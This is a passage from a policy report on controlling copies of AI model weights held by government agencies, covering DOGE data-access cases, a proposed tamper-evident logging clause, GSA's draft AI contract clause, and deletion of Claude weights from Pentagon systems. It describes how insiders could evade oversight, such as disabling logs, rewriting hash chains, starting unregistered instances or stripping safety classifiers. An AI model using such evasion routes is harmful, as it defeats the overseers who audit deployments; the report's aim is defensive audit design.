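The board's spokesman told NPR that DOGE had neither requested nor received access, and that an internal investigation had found no breach. Board officials later told GAO auditors that DOGE first contacted them on April 15, the day after the disclosure. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) reports that two DOGE staff members assigned to the board never signed in between April 16 and July 25. GAO left out the earlier weeks to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general, so its finding doesn't test what Berulis described. Alms (2026) reports that his lawyers raised the same objection. The inspector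 general's investigation was still open in July 2026, according to beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), a repost of a Wired report.

GAO could not verify how much access the two staff members' accounts on individual systems had given them, because the board had deleted those accounts in August 2025, before the auditors asked to see them. The main network accounts and their sign-in logs survived, although Wired's report implies that the record of what DOGE had opened was gone.

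### A faction with valid signatures

DOGE was not quite a "faction", because a presidential order gave it access to agency systems. But that order did not cover some of what its members did at the SSA. The agency told the court it had no evidence that anyone outside the team knew about the agreement with the political group. By contrast, the officials who approved the cloud copy held the offices responsible for such approvals.

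A vendor's contract that requires the agency to authorize every instance of the model in writing won't stop a small group that includes the official who signs. Borges's career colleagues correctly identified the risk and referred it to the chief information officer, as policy required. An approval requirement limits such a group only if at least one approver is outside its influence, preferably in another institution.

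Auditors who investigate afterwards also struggle to establish how much access a group had. GAO spent 18 months examining DOGE's access at six agencies. Four reported that DOGE teams could use more than 23 systems, but did not provide enough information for GAO to determine how much access the teams had. The other two, the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs, did not answer GAO's questions about systems. Two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*.

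GAO did better at the Treasury bureau that makes federal payments, where it established that the bureau had not fully implemented its security controls and that a DOGE team member had failed to secure information properly. The auditors were equally independent in both reviews, but an auditor who must request records from the agency under investigation depends on that agency's cooperation. A contract should therefore require records to be sent outside the agency automatically, as they are made.

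### What carries over to model weights

Administrator rights pose almost the same danger for model weights. Whoever administers the cloud account that stores the weights can copy them, let others in and usually configure the logging. An agency that keeps weights in its own cloud account could face the same sequence of requests as the SSA. A team asks for a test environment, then for the real model instead of a small substitute, then for the right to run the environment itself. Each request has a respectable reason, and the weights never leave the agency's network.

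A copied model takes much more hardware to use than a copied database. Someone can search the database on a laptop, but the model needs a server full of accelerators for as long as the group wants answers. A person who steals data has to escape notice only once, while a group running a secret instance has to keep escaping it, because its accelerators appear in bills, electricity use and job schedules every day. These records offer less protection on an installation as large as Venado.

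Access to weights is also easier to audit than access to records about people. Employees query a database all day, so an improper search is hard to find among millions of proper ones. Software reads an entire weights file only to load, copy or check it. On a small deployment, that may happen only a few dozen times a week, so one person can review every log entry.

### What a logging clause should require

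A logging clause could list five kinds of event and name the system that must record each one.

| Event | What the record contains | System that writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Read of the weights file, including backups | Account, time, amount read, destination | Storage |
| Release of a decryption key | Which program and machine asked, and who approved | Key service |
| Start or stop of an instance | Machine, fingerprint of the weights, version of the safety stack, approval number | Job scheduler |
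| Change to a safeguard | Old version, new version, both approvers | The system that installs the safety stack |
| Change to administrator rights or to logging | Accounts created, promoted or deleted; logs paused or redirected | Account directory |

The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An instance that loads a retrained model would therefore show an unfamiliar fingerprint. The last row is included because, according to Berulis, the missing information was about the accounts and the logs themselves. Different people should administer these systems, so that one administrator can't erase an event from all of them. The cloud bill is also worth sending.

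The list leaves out prompts and answers, so these records would not reveal an official misusing an approved instance. Detecting such misuse requires something like the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor produces, and someone independent to read them. Leaving out prompts and answers also means the records contain far fewer secrets and can go to more people.

The operator should send each record, as it is made, to at least two parties outside its own management. The agency's inspector general is an obvious choice because the office has investigative powers and staff who can hold security clearances, though a president can remove an inspector general. Vendor employees with clearances are another option. The vendor has a commercial reason to look for unlicensed copies, but it may hesitate to accuse a large customer.

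Even bare counts can be sensitive, because a sudden doubling of a military command's instances may reveal a coming operation. The vendor might therefore receive only weekly totals of approved instances and loads, while the inspector general gets everything. At an air-gapped site, the records could leave over a one-way link or by courier on write-once discs. In the most secret programs, everyone cleared to read the log may answer to the same official, in which case the clause achieves very little.

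**Tampering.** Each record should include the fingerprint of the record before it. If *r*ₙ is the newest record and H is the function that computes fingerprints, then

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁).

Changing record 500 changes its fingerprint and every later one. An administrator could recompute the whole chain, so the outside recipients need to already hold copies of earlier fingerprints. If they receive the latest one every hour, an insider can rewrite at most the past hour undetected. The system should also send a numbered entry every hour even when nothing has happened, because otherwise a disabled log looks the same as a quiet day. The contract should treat an unexplained gap as itself a breach, or switching off the log becomes the easiest way to avoid consequences.

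A chain protects only the records a system has already written. If an administrator stops the storage system from recording a read, the chain stays intact even though the event is missing. Comparing the storage log with the key log and the bill can reveal the omission.

**Retention.** One of the tools Berulis used went back only 30 days. The SSA's use of an outside server came before a court ten months after it happened, and GAO's audit took 18 months. Keeping the records until five years after the operator deletes its last copy of the weights would allow for such delays. Storage is no obstacle, since ten thousand records a day at 1,000 bytes each come to 3.65 gigabytes a year. The clause should also forbid the agency from deleting an account's history when its user leaves.

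An agency could object that the clause slows urgent work and gives foreign spies another target. Most of the clause would cause little delay, because recording an event doesn't require anyone's permission. The exception is the second approver for safeguard changes, where an emergency procedure with review the next day would be a reasonable compromise. The spying risk is a more serious objection and a good reason to limit the detail in the records and the number of recipients, though two recipients is about the minimum.

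### Explaining the thirteenth load

Suppose an agency's register lists 12 approved instances, each on its own eight-accelerator server. Over a week, the storage log shows 13 full reads of the 1-terabyte weights file, and an auditor in the inspector general's office has to account for the extra read.

| Possible explanation | What the other records should show |
|---|---|
| An instance crashed and restarted | A stop on a registered machine, then a key release and a start there with the same fingerprint and safety stack |
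| Someone made a backup | No key release, and a destination in approved backup storage |
| Software checked the file for damage | No key release, no new copy, no accelerators in use |
| Evaluators ran a test | A key release, a start and a stop, with an approval number that predates the load |
| Someone started an unapproved instance | A key release, a machine missing from the register, and busy accelerators |

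The auditor would start with the key log. If it lists only 12 releases, the thirteenth read probably produced an encrypted file that nobody could run yet, and the auditor needs to find out where that file went. A backup would be legitimate, but someone must still delete it when the contract ends. If the log lists 13 releases, the model could have run, so the auditor looks for a matching stop and restart.

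Next, the auditor checks the hardware. Twelve instances should occupy 96 accelerators. If the job scheduler or the bill shows 104 in use, there is an extra server. The auditor then asks whoever started it for the approval and confirms the answer with someone who doesn't report to that person. "It was a test" could be true, but it is also a convenient excuse, so the approval number must have been issued before the model was loaded.

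Real logs would be messier. If each of the 12 instances restarted once a day, the week would contain 84 ordinary restarts, and the auditor would need software to pair stops with starts so that a person reviewed only the unmatched entries. Matching totals also wouldn't rule out an extra instance. One machine can pass the weights from its memory to another, so 12 reads of the file could produce 13 instances. The accelerator count is the better check in that case.

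### After a copy leaves

Suppose the thirteenth read was a transfer to another agency's account. The log would record the transfer but nothing that happened to the copy afterward. The people who hold the copy could duplicate it or train away its refusals on machines that the contract does not cover. Checking the original system would not show how many copies exist. If the holders have only the encrypted file, the key service can still deny them the key, but withholding the key does not protect weights that somebody copied after decryption.

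The SSA was in a similar position with its outside server. It could establish that data had gone there, but not which data or whether it was still there. Borges told Fowler and colleagues, "You cannot close Pandora's box again," about a database that has left the agency. A stolen model goes out of date faster than personal data such as a birthplace, and its holders still need accelerators to run it, but neither fact helps an auditor find the copy.

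The log's most valuable entry is therefore the one showing that the file has left, and it has to arrive quickly. An hourly report could reach the inspector general after the whole file had been copied over a fast link, so any transfer of the full file to an unregistered machine should trigger an alarm immediately and preferably pause until a second person approves it.

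## The General Services Administration's draft AI clause: what standard terms cover and leave out

Federal agencies often order AI through contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, has set up in advance with standard clauses. In 2026, GSA drafted such a clause for AI, numbered 552.239-7001. It would give contractors detailed duties to protect the government's data, but almost none that concern copies of the model.

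### Two drafts and no final clause

GSA's March 6 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was part of a planned update to the Multiple Award Schedule, the agency's catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. Contractors objected, and GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and put the clause off until the next update (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). Bradley (2026) warned that companies already on the Schedule would then have 60 days to accept the clause or risk losing their contracts.

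GSA published a heavily revised draft on June 17 and took comments until August 3. The official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), describes this as a way to gather feedback before "future action", which could be formal rulemaking or a deviation, a quicker way for an agency to depart from the standard purchasing rules. GSA doesn't appear to have adopted a final clause since then.

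The March draft would have applied to any purchase of "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The June draft would apply only when a large language model processes government data. It exempts models that are embedded in common products, such as word processors, or are incidental to what the agency is buying. But it would cover all GSA contracts, not just the Schedule. Government data includes prompts and answers, so Pullin and colleagues think an official's question to a contractor's chatbot would probably count.

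If a military office ordered a chatbot through GSA, the clause would presumably apply to that order too. The Pentagon's own agreements with OpenAI, Google and other companies are separate contracts, so the clause wouldn't cover them.

Both drafts take precedence over the vendor's own terms. In March, GSA wrote that "this clause controls" if the clause and those terms conflict, and the June wording has the same effect. On a GSA order, a usage policy like Anthropic's for Claude Gov would therefore apply only where it didn't conflict with the clause.

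Contractors object to the ranking for a different reason. Many of them resell or build on another company's model and can't rewrite that company's terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), a filing from an association of government contractors, asks GSA to let the clause override commercial terms only on the security of government data.

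### The license and the ban on refusals

The March draft gave the government an irrevocable license to use the AI system for the length of the contract "for any lawful Government purpose". This is close to wording Anthropic had refused from the Pentagon. The license covered use through "agreed-upon methods", so an agency could send requests to a model but had no right to receive the weights.

Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA added that this did not require retraining or "alteration of model weights", which is the draft's only mention of weights. On the most natural reading, a vendor could have left the model's trained refusals in place but would have had to switch off any classifier that blocked lawful requests under the vendor's own policy. The official deployment would then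 have had nearly as few restrictions as a copy of the weights run without the vendor's classifiers.

The civil liberties groups CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) criticized both provisions. They argued that vendors would have to provide answers regardless of risk, and that "lawful" is a weak limit because existing law hasn't caught up with what AI makes possible. They also called the ban and its exception contradictory. The two are compatible if the ban covers only the software around the model. But refusals trained into the model also reflect a vendor's policies, and the draft doesn't explain how to tell a forbidden refusal from a permitted one.

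The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation said some lawful uses could violate civil liberties, such as psychological profiling of people applying for benefits and loyalty screening of employees, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks in GSA’s draft AI procurement* (2026). An industry group, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, also warned that the proposal could compromise the government's efforts to adopt AI, as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Warns GSA Any Lawful Use AI Procurement Stipulation Poses Grave Risks*.

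GSA responded by narrowing the license. The June version is "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*. It covers only the model's commercially available features unless the parties specify otherwise. An agency therefore couldn't use the standard license to require a special version with fewer refusals. It would have to write that requirement into the order, where a lawyer or auditor could find it. But the agency drafts the scope of work, and a vague one, such as "data analysis", would permit much of what the March license did.

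Lawyers disagree about whether the clause still bans refusals. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, list the ban among the provisions that stayed largely the same, while Pullin and colleagues write that it was removed. Pullin and colleagues are probably right, because Venable doesn't include the ban among the rights it lists under the June license, and EPIC (2026), which had opposed the ban, welcomed the removal of a requirement to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes".

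The license is still irrevocable, which Business Software Alliance (2026) calls contrary to standard practice. On a GSA order, an irrevocable license would at least complicate a threat to terminate like the one in OpenAI's Pentagon deal. But a vendor that hosts the model could still close the account and argue about it in court afterwards.

### Who owns a model adapted with government data

Under both drafts, the government owns its data and all "Custom Developments", while the vendor keeps the base model. In March, GSA defined custom developments to include models trained or fine-tuned for the government under the contract. The contractor must reserve them for the government's exclusive use and treat them as confidential.

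This division is hard to apply to a fine-tuned model. If W is the vendor's original set of weights and Δ is the set of changes that training on an agency's files produces, the adapted model is

W′ = W + Δ.

The vendor owns the original weights and the government owns the customization, but the customized model runs from a single file that contains both. Anyone who has that file has nearly everything of value in the original model.

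Low-rank adaptation, a common technique, keeps an agency's changes separate from the vendor's original weights. A model's weights are arranged in tables of numbers called matrices. Instead of changing every number in a matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns, engineers train two thin matrices, B (*d* × *r*) and A (*r* × *d*), and use their product, Δ = BA, as the change. With *d* = 8,192 and *r* = 16, they train 262,144 numbers instead of about 67 million, or 0.4 percent as many. An agency could take that small file with it when it changed vendors, and the vendor would lose nothing, because the file is useless without the original weights. GSA's definition seems to cover both methods, and it includes no preference for the one that keeps the two owners' property separate.

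An agency can also own an adapted model without having a copy of it. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete the government's data and any custom developments from its systems and certify the deletion in writing. An agency that had not already obtained a copy would lose the model.

The June draft may offer a remedy, because it requires contractors to provide tools for the "migration of Government Data and Custom Developments", as quoted by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement. An agency could argue that this entitles it to the complete adapted file, W′. A vendor would reply that it still owns the base model, and that the June draft says contractors need not disclose model weights. But Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes that protection as an exception to the contractor's documentation duties, so it may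 not apply to migration. An agency could obtain a full copy of a frontier model this way, perhaps without either side having intended it when they signed.

Contractors object to the ownership rule for commercial reasons. The Coalition fears that contractors would lose prompt libraries and working methods they use for all their customers, and wants them to keep the right to reuse custom developments. The Business Software Alliance would limit government ownership to work that a company does exclusively for the government and with government money. It gives the example of a company that improves its fraud detection worldwide and makes a small adjustment for one agency.

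Their point about prompts and general tools is fair, but it's much weaker for weights trained on an agency's files, because a right to reuse those weights would leave the vendor with a model that may reveal government records. GSA could easily treat the two differently.

### What the privacy rules hide from the vendor

Most of the clause concerns the data that passes through a model. Contractors may not use it to train or improve models for other customers, or in their marketing. They must keep it separate from other customers' data and on agreed premises or services. The June draft adds bans on selling the data and transferring it to anyone the contract doesn't authorize.

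These are useful protections against the vendor, which might otherwise learn a lot from an agency's questions, but none of them restricts what the agency does with the model. A contractor that moved prompts to an unapproved data center would be in breach, but the same rule wouldn't stop it from moving the base weights there, because the weights aren't government data.

GSA's "eyes off" handling rules would make misuse harder for the vendor to notice. The March draft let contractors' staff read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and required them to log each occasion. The June draft requires technical controls that keep staff from seeing the data during normal operations. Audit logs must track the processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data".

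OpenAI's deal for classified networks relies partly on having cleared researchers "in the loop". On a GSA order, however, such researchers couldn't routinely read flagged requests unless the contracting officer, the official who signs for the agency, had authorized it. A classifier could still block requests automatically, but the vendor's staff would need the customer's permission to look into a suspicious pattern.

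CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC had raised a version of this problem in April, warning that the March rule could hinder routine safety work. GSA then made the rule stricter. EPIC's summary of the comments it filed with three other groups in August praises the privacy protections and doesn't repeat the objection. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement did raise the issue, asking GSA to state whether people may review data for safety or to detect abuse.

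Privacy and oversight conflict here, and GSA has good reason to keep a company's employees out of tax and medical records. But if the vendor can't look, someone else outside the agency's management should be able to, and the drafts don't assign that job to anyone.

An agency could also reasonably refuse to let a vendor search the logs for unlicensed copies of its model, because both drafts count logs as government data. The drafts exempt technical measurements, such as processing times, that contain no government information or "usage context", so a vendor could probably see how many accelerators its model was occupying. But a record of which official started an instance would belong to the government, and the vendor could use it only to perform the contract.

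### Reports, notices and decommissioning costs

Contractors must report security incidents within 72 hours to the contracting officer and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that coordinates cyber defense. They must then send daily updates and preserve the relevant logs for at least 90 days.

This duty would probably cover an outsider's theft of weights from a contractor's servers, but it might not cover a copy that officials ordered. The drafts take their definition of an incident from a federal statute, which covers threats to information or systems "without lawful authority", as well as violations of law or security policy. If the officials who ordered the copy also had the authority to approve it, as in the alleged copying at the Social Security Administration, a contractor might not recognize a reportable incident. A report to CISA would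 at least go outside the agency, but 90 days is a short time to keep evidence of a copy that may not be discovered until much later.

The Coalition complains that the reporting rules duplicate several existing ones and asks GSA to define which incidents are specific to AI. GSA could respond by making an unauthorized copy or instance of a model a reportable event, whoever ordered it.

The June draft improves the records of who runs a model. Contractors must identify every company that fills one of four roles: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. Crowell & Moring summarize the definition of the operator as the company that hosts the model and runs it on cloud infrastructure. The contracting officer would therefore know which company is most able to start an extra instance, which the public still doesn't know for OpenAI's classified deployment. If the contract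 sets no date, the contractor has 120 days after starting work to identify these companies.

Contractors must also give 30 days' notice before they replace a model or change its operator, and they must report any change that "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" within seven days of identifying it. The reporting requirement might expose a contractor's engineer who quietly removed a classifier for a friendly official, if someone at the company noticed and the contracting officer wasn't involved. Notice goes only to the government, so an agency that removed the safeguards itself would have no duty under the clause to tell the vendor.

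Companies that build on other firms' models say these deadlines are impractical because they may learn of a change only from the developer's release notes. The Coalition wants to limit the duty to what a contractor knows or could reasonably discover.

The provision on decommissioning costs determines who pays but doesn't specify what anyone must shut down or erase. Under the March draft, a contractor would owe "reasonable decommissioning costs" if the agency ended the contract because the model broke GSA's "Unbiased AI Principles". These principles, which follow a 2025 executive order, require truthful answers and forbid responses that favor "ideological dogmas". After contractors objected, GSA capped the liability and limited it to cases where a company fails to fix a problem after written notice. The cap is a percentage that the contracting officer fills in, so companies still can't judge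 the risk when they bid.

This penalty gives the government some influence over a model's training. EPIC and its partners argue that the principles are too vague to measure, and that officials could use their own benchmarks to press developers into changing models for political reasons. The June draft requires contractors to "ensure" compliance, while the March draft asked only for "commercial efforts". Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to check how their vendors' safety policies handle politically sensitive questions. An official who wanted a model to refuse fewer requests could describe some of its refusals as ideological.

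### The drafts and the five powers

The March draft does not limit how many copies of a base model may exist or how many instances may run, and the main published accounts of the June draft mention no such limit. The table shows what each version provides on the five powers of custody.

| Power | March 6 draft | June 17 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Government data stays on agreed premises or services; no location for the base weights | Same rule for data; the contractor must also name the company that hosts the model |
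| Decrypt | Encryption is one way to separate government data; no rule on keys to the weights | Encryption must keep contractors' staff from reading the data; no known rule on keys to the weights |
| Start | Authorized officials and contractors may use the system for any lawful purpose | They may use it within the scope of the contract or order |
| Alter | The government owns adapted models and the vendor keeps the base model | Same division; the contractor must also support migration of custom developments |
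| Read logs | The government owns the logs and gets tools to keep records of data processing | Same ownership; audit logs must leave out the data itself |

The clause also places its duties on contractors. The June draft passes them down to subcontractors and suppliers through four supplementary clauses, one for each role, so a cloud company that runs the model would have obligations even if it never signed the main contract. But the clause is weakest when an agency loads the weights onto its own machines and controls them directly, because the agency is then the operator and no contractor has the operator's duties.

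In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency buys a model through GSA and has a contractor run it in the agency's own cloud account. The order covers summaries of disability claims. A senior official asks one of the contractor's administrators to start a second instance without the usual filters, then uses it to search employees' emails for signs of disloyalty.

Under the March draft, the official could have argued that the license covered this work, provided it was lawful, and the vendor couldn't have relied on its own policy to object. Under the June draft, the work falls outside the order, so the official has exceeded the license. The vendor has a better legal case but is no more likely to find out about the violation, because it doesn't run the account, the privacy rules keep its staff from seeing the prompts, and nobody has to tell it about the second instance. The contractor should report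 the missing filters within seven days, but that will happen only if someone other than the cooperating administrator finds out.

### What a weights clause would add

A data clause controls the information that goes into and comes out of a model, while a weights clause would control the weights file and every copy made from it. A buyer needs both when the weights leave the vendor's control. An agency can run ten unapproved instances without breaching a data clause, as long as the prompts stay on the agreed premises, and a vendor can keep control of its weights while misusing a customer's prompts.

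GSA could extend several of its data rules to cover model weights. The rule on agreed premises could become a list of the machines allowed to hold the weights, with a named person outside the program approving any transfer. The right to use the model could cap the number of instances, and the incident rule could require the agency to report an unauthorized copy to its inspector general and the vendor. An adapted model would need its own entry on the list, because it belongs to the government but contains the vendor's work.

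GSA has decent reasons to leave weights terms out of a standard clause. Many of its customers buy a vendor-hosted chatbot and never receive the weights, and contractors already complain that the clause is too long and too broad. But GSA could make the terms apply only when a customer or intermediary receives the weights, so that an office buying an ordinary subscription could ignore them.

The June draft already defines some of the words such terms would need. Its definition of an AI system, as quoted by the Business Software Alliance, covers the model, the hosting infrastructure, "guardrails" and "monitoring systems". A contract using that definition could require every instance of the model to run within the whole approved system. The alliance wants GSA to delete the list because it would cover ordinary search tools and databases. GSA could exempt those tools and keep the words that distinguish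 a model from its safeguards.

The difficulty is getting vendors to sign. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says the large AI companies offer standard terms that a reseller can't change, and suggests that GSA negotiate with them directly and publish a list of the companies that accept the government's terms. It would be sensible to settle custody of the weights in those negotiations too, because GSA would be bargaining for many agencies at once and the vendors have their own commercial reasons to want a limit on copies.

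## Removing Claude from Pentagon systems: what deletion requires and how it could be checked

GSA's drafts would require contractors to delete an agency's data when a contract ends, but they don't cover the vendor's weights. After the government broke with Anthropic in a dispute over the company's two usage limits, civilian agencies cut off Claude within days, while the Pentagon needed about seven months. It is still unclear whether anyone has erased the Pentagon's copies of the weights.

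### Cutting off hosted access

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology. That day, GSA told other agencies it was suspending all Anthropic models on USAi, its government AI platform, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Office of Personnel Management also blocked Claude immediately. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3, and by the end of that week the models were gone from the Treasury's systems. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security asked for firewall blocks.

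These measures block access to a model without deleting it. A firewall block changes the agency's own network, but the weights stay on a server run by Anthropic or a cloud company, where other customers continue to use them. An agency that only sent requests has no weights to erase, so most civilian offices probably only had to cut off access. They could restore it by reversing the same settings.

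### The Pentagon's removal order

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave military leaders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The court dates her memo March 5, but CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it March 6. The order extended to systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, and to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

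That deadline would have fallen at the start of September. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that Davies signed a second, nearly identical memo on April 2, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29. The new memo dropped the first memo's description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk", possibly because Judge Lin had temporarily blocked one of the two designations a week earlier.

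Some of the delay was technical. Scientific American reported that staff had to remove Claude from each system separately, and that any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified system. In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The order also moved slowly through the bureaucracy. The Air Force issued its own version on May 21, and its research laboratory's notice to contractors is dated July 9. The laboratory asked contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and to remove all of the products by September 1.

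On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest of the classified work would follow by the end of the month. He said Palantir's work, including its Maven Smart System, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon has since stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, according to an October 5 BBC report summarized in Korean by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. If that is right, the removal took about 220 days from the president's order.

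Davies could grant exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). A unit had to show that it had no viable alternative for work critical to national security and submit a plan to reduce the risk. None of the coverage of the removal names a unit that received an exemption.

The National Security Agency (NSA) may have had an exemption. Lin cited press reports that the agency began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model around April, after Davies had ordered Anthropic's products out. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June, when the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Davies may have granted an exemption privately, or officials may have treated Mythos as outside her order.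 It is unclear whether the October announcement covers any parts of the NSA that kept access.

### Why an unused model may still be on the disk

To replace a model on a classified platform, the operator installs the new model, gets it approved and changes the software so that requests go to it. Someone then has to shut down the old instances, delete the old weights from storage and deal with the backups. Michael's 90 percent appears to measure how much work had moved to other models, so a platform could count as fully moved while the old weights were still on its disks.

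Davies ordered the removal of Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks". Read literally, that includes a weights file on a Pentagon server, but the reported compliance checks were about use. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, describes a confusing mix of forms. Some had a checkbox for whether the company "does" or "does not" use Anthropic's products on a contract, and at least one was so badly worded that a company could arguably tick either box. Longer questionnaires covered subcontractors, future plans and how soon the company could remove the products. Many of these cited the federal law against false statements. None of the forms Mayer Brown describes has a question about where copies of the weights are or how they were erased.

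*GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), a notice from the large defense contractor General Atomics, was even vaguer. It told suppliers to take "appropriate measures, as needed" and warned that the company might check on them.

The published accounts of Davies's memos, the court's findings and Michael's remarks don't mention anyone deleting the Claude Gov weights, returning them to Anthropic or certifying their destruction. This is only weak evidence that copies still exist, because Anthropic's agreements with its contractors may require deletion, and the Pentagon may have ordered it in a document it hasn't released.

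An operator could also have good reasons to keep the old model for a while. The operator can switch back if the replacement fails, and investigators may want to rerun an analysis that influenced a military decision. Breaking Defense pointed out in July that a court ruling against the government could force agencies to undo the removal, so a cautious administrator might have kept a copy while the lawsuits were unresolved. But that copy could stay on a disk for years because nobody has the job of deleting it.

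### What counts as erasure

Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the disk's index, and the data stays until something else overwrites it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, covers more thorough methods in its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which it revised in 2025. NIST uses "sanitization" for any process that makes the data on a storage device infeasible to recover with a given level of effort. It distinguishes three levels:

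- Clearing, for example by overwriting the data with ordinary commands, protects against simple recovery tools.
- Purging makes recovery infeasible even in a well-equipped laboratory, but can leave the drive usable.
- Destroying also makes recovery infeasible, and leaves the drive unusable. Shredding and melting are examples.

Cryptographic erasure purges encrypted data by destroying the key. It suits model weights because the files are large and a typical key is only 32 bytes long. Overwriting a 1-terabyte file at a gigabyte per second takes almost 17 minutes for each copy, while destroying every copy of the key makes all the files encrypted with it unreadable at once, including any on a backup tape in another state.

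Destroying the encryption key does not make the weights unusable if someone saved them without encryption, encrypted them again with a different key, or copied the original key. A running instance also has usable weights in its working memory, so the operator must stop every instance before destroying the key.

A cloud company can't shred a drive that also holds other customers' data, so cryptographic erasure is often its only practical choice. An agency with its own classified machines can destroy the drives, and the NSA's rules for classified storage are generally stricter than NIST's. Because the drives may contain secret data, the agency usually can't return them to the vendor, which has to rely on what someone inside the facility reports.

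An operator can use NIST's guidance to erase a drive properly. The guidance doesn't show how many drives hold a copy of Claude, so a deletion clause also needs to cover how to find them.

### The parts of a deletion clause

The clause should first require the operator to keep an inventory from the day the weights arrive, because one compiled in the last week before deletion would depend on people's memories. Each entry needs the file's fingerprint, its location, the person responsible for it, the key that opens it and the reason it exists. "Claude" is too vague for an entry, because the same company may legitimately have other copies. Amazon sells Claude to the public, and contractors can keep using it for work unrelated to their federal contracts, as Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains.

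Organizations keep backups at a second site so they can recover from a fire or an attack, and backup software often makes new copies automatically. A routine recovery could restore the file after the operator has deleted the main copy. The deletion clause should name the recovery sites it covers, require scheduled backups to stop before deletion starts, and set a date by which the last backup must be unreadable.

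The clause also has to define which adapted models count as copies. A fine-tuned model contains nearly all of the original, and so does a compressed version, though its fingerprint is different. A distilled model, which is trained to imitate the original's answers, contains none of the original weights but may reproduce much of its behavior. A vendor would want all three deleted, while an agency would want to keep whatever it had paid to develop. One reasonable compromise is to delete the fine-tuned and compressed versions, let the agency keep any changes stored separately from the base model, and decide at the start whether distillation is allowed, since the parties are unlikely to agree on that once they are in a dispute.

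The operator should record where all copies of each key are, including any in the key service's backups. The log should show that the last instance stopped before the operator destroyed the key, and that nobody exported the key in the meantime.

Next, a named official who had the authority to search the systems should sign a certificate. It should list the copies erased, the method used for each, the systems searched and any systems that were off limits. Mayer Brown advises contractors to avoid "certifying more than the company has actually verified". Any careful lawyer will give the same advice about a deletion certificate, so the contract should specify how much the company has to verify.

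Finally, someone other than the custodian has to check the deletion. The vendor knows what its files look like and has a reason to search hard, but a secret facility may not admit the vendor's staff, especially after a dispute. The Pentagon would have been unlikely to invite Anthropic's engineers to inspect its servers in September. An inspector general's office could get in but might not recognize a compressed copy. The vendor could supply the fingerprints and search tools, and the inspector general's staff could run them. The contract should name the inspector at the start, while the parties are still on good terms.

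### Seven recorded copies and an eighth

Suppose a contractor has run a model for the Pentagon for a year. Its inventory lists seven copies, all encrypted with the same key.

| Copy | Location | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main storage | Unreadable once the key is gone, then overwritten |
| 2 | Duplicate in a second building | Same |
| 3 | Disaster-recovery site | Same |
| 4 | Monthly backup tape | Unreadable once the key is gone, shredded later |
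| 5 | Cloud provider's test system | Unreadable once the key is gone, then overwritten |
| 6 | Pentagon evaluators' test system | Same |
| 7 | Fine-tuned version | Same |
| 8 (not in the inventory) | Local disk of a spare server, unencrypted | Nothing |

An engineer made the eighth copy one weekend in the fourth month, saving the decrypted weights on a spare server because the instances were restarting slowly. This sped up the restarts, but nobody added the copy to the inventory, and the engineer later left the company.

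When the contract ends, the contractor stops the instances, destroys the key and erases the seven files. A manager accurately certifies in writing that the company has erased every copy in the attached inventory, and the inspector tests all seven locations and finds nothing readable. But the inventory omits a copy on the spare server, so anyone who can log in there can still load the model.

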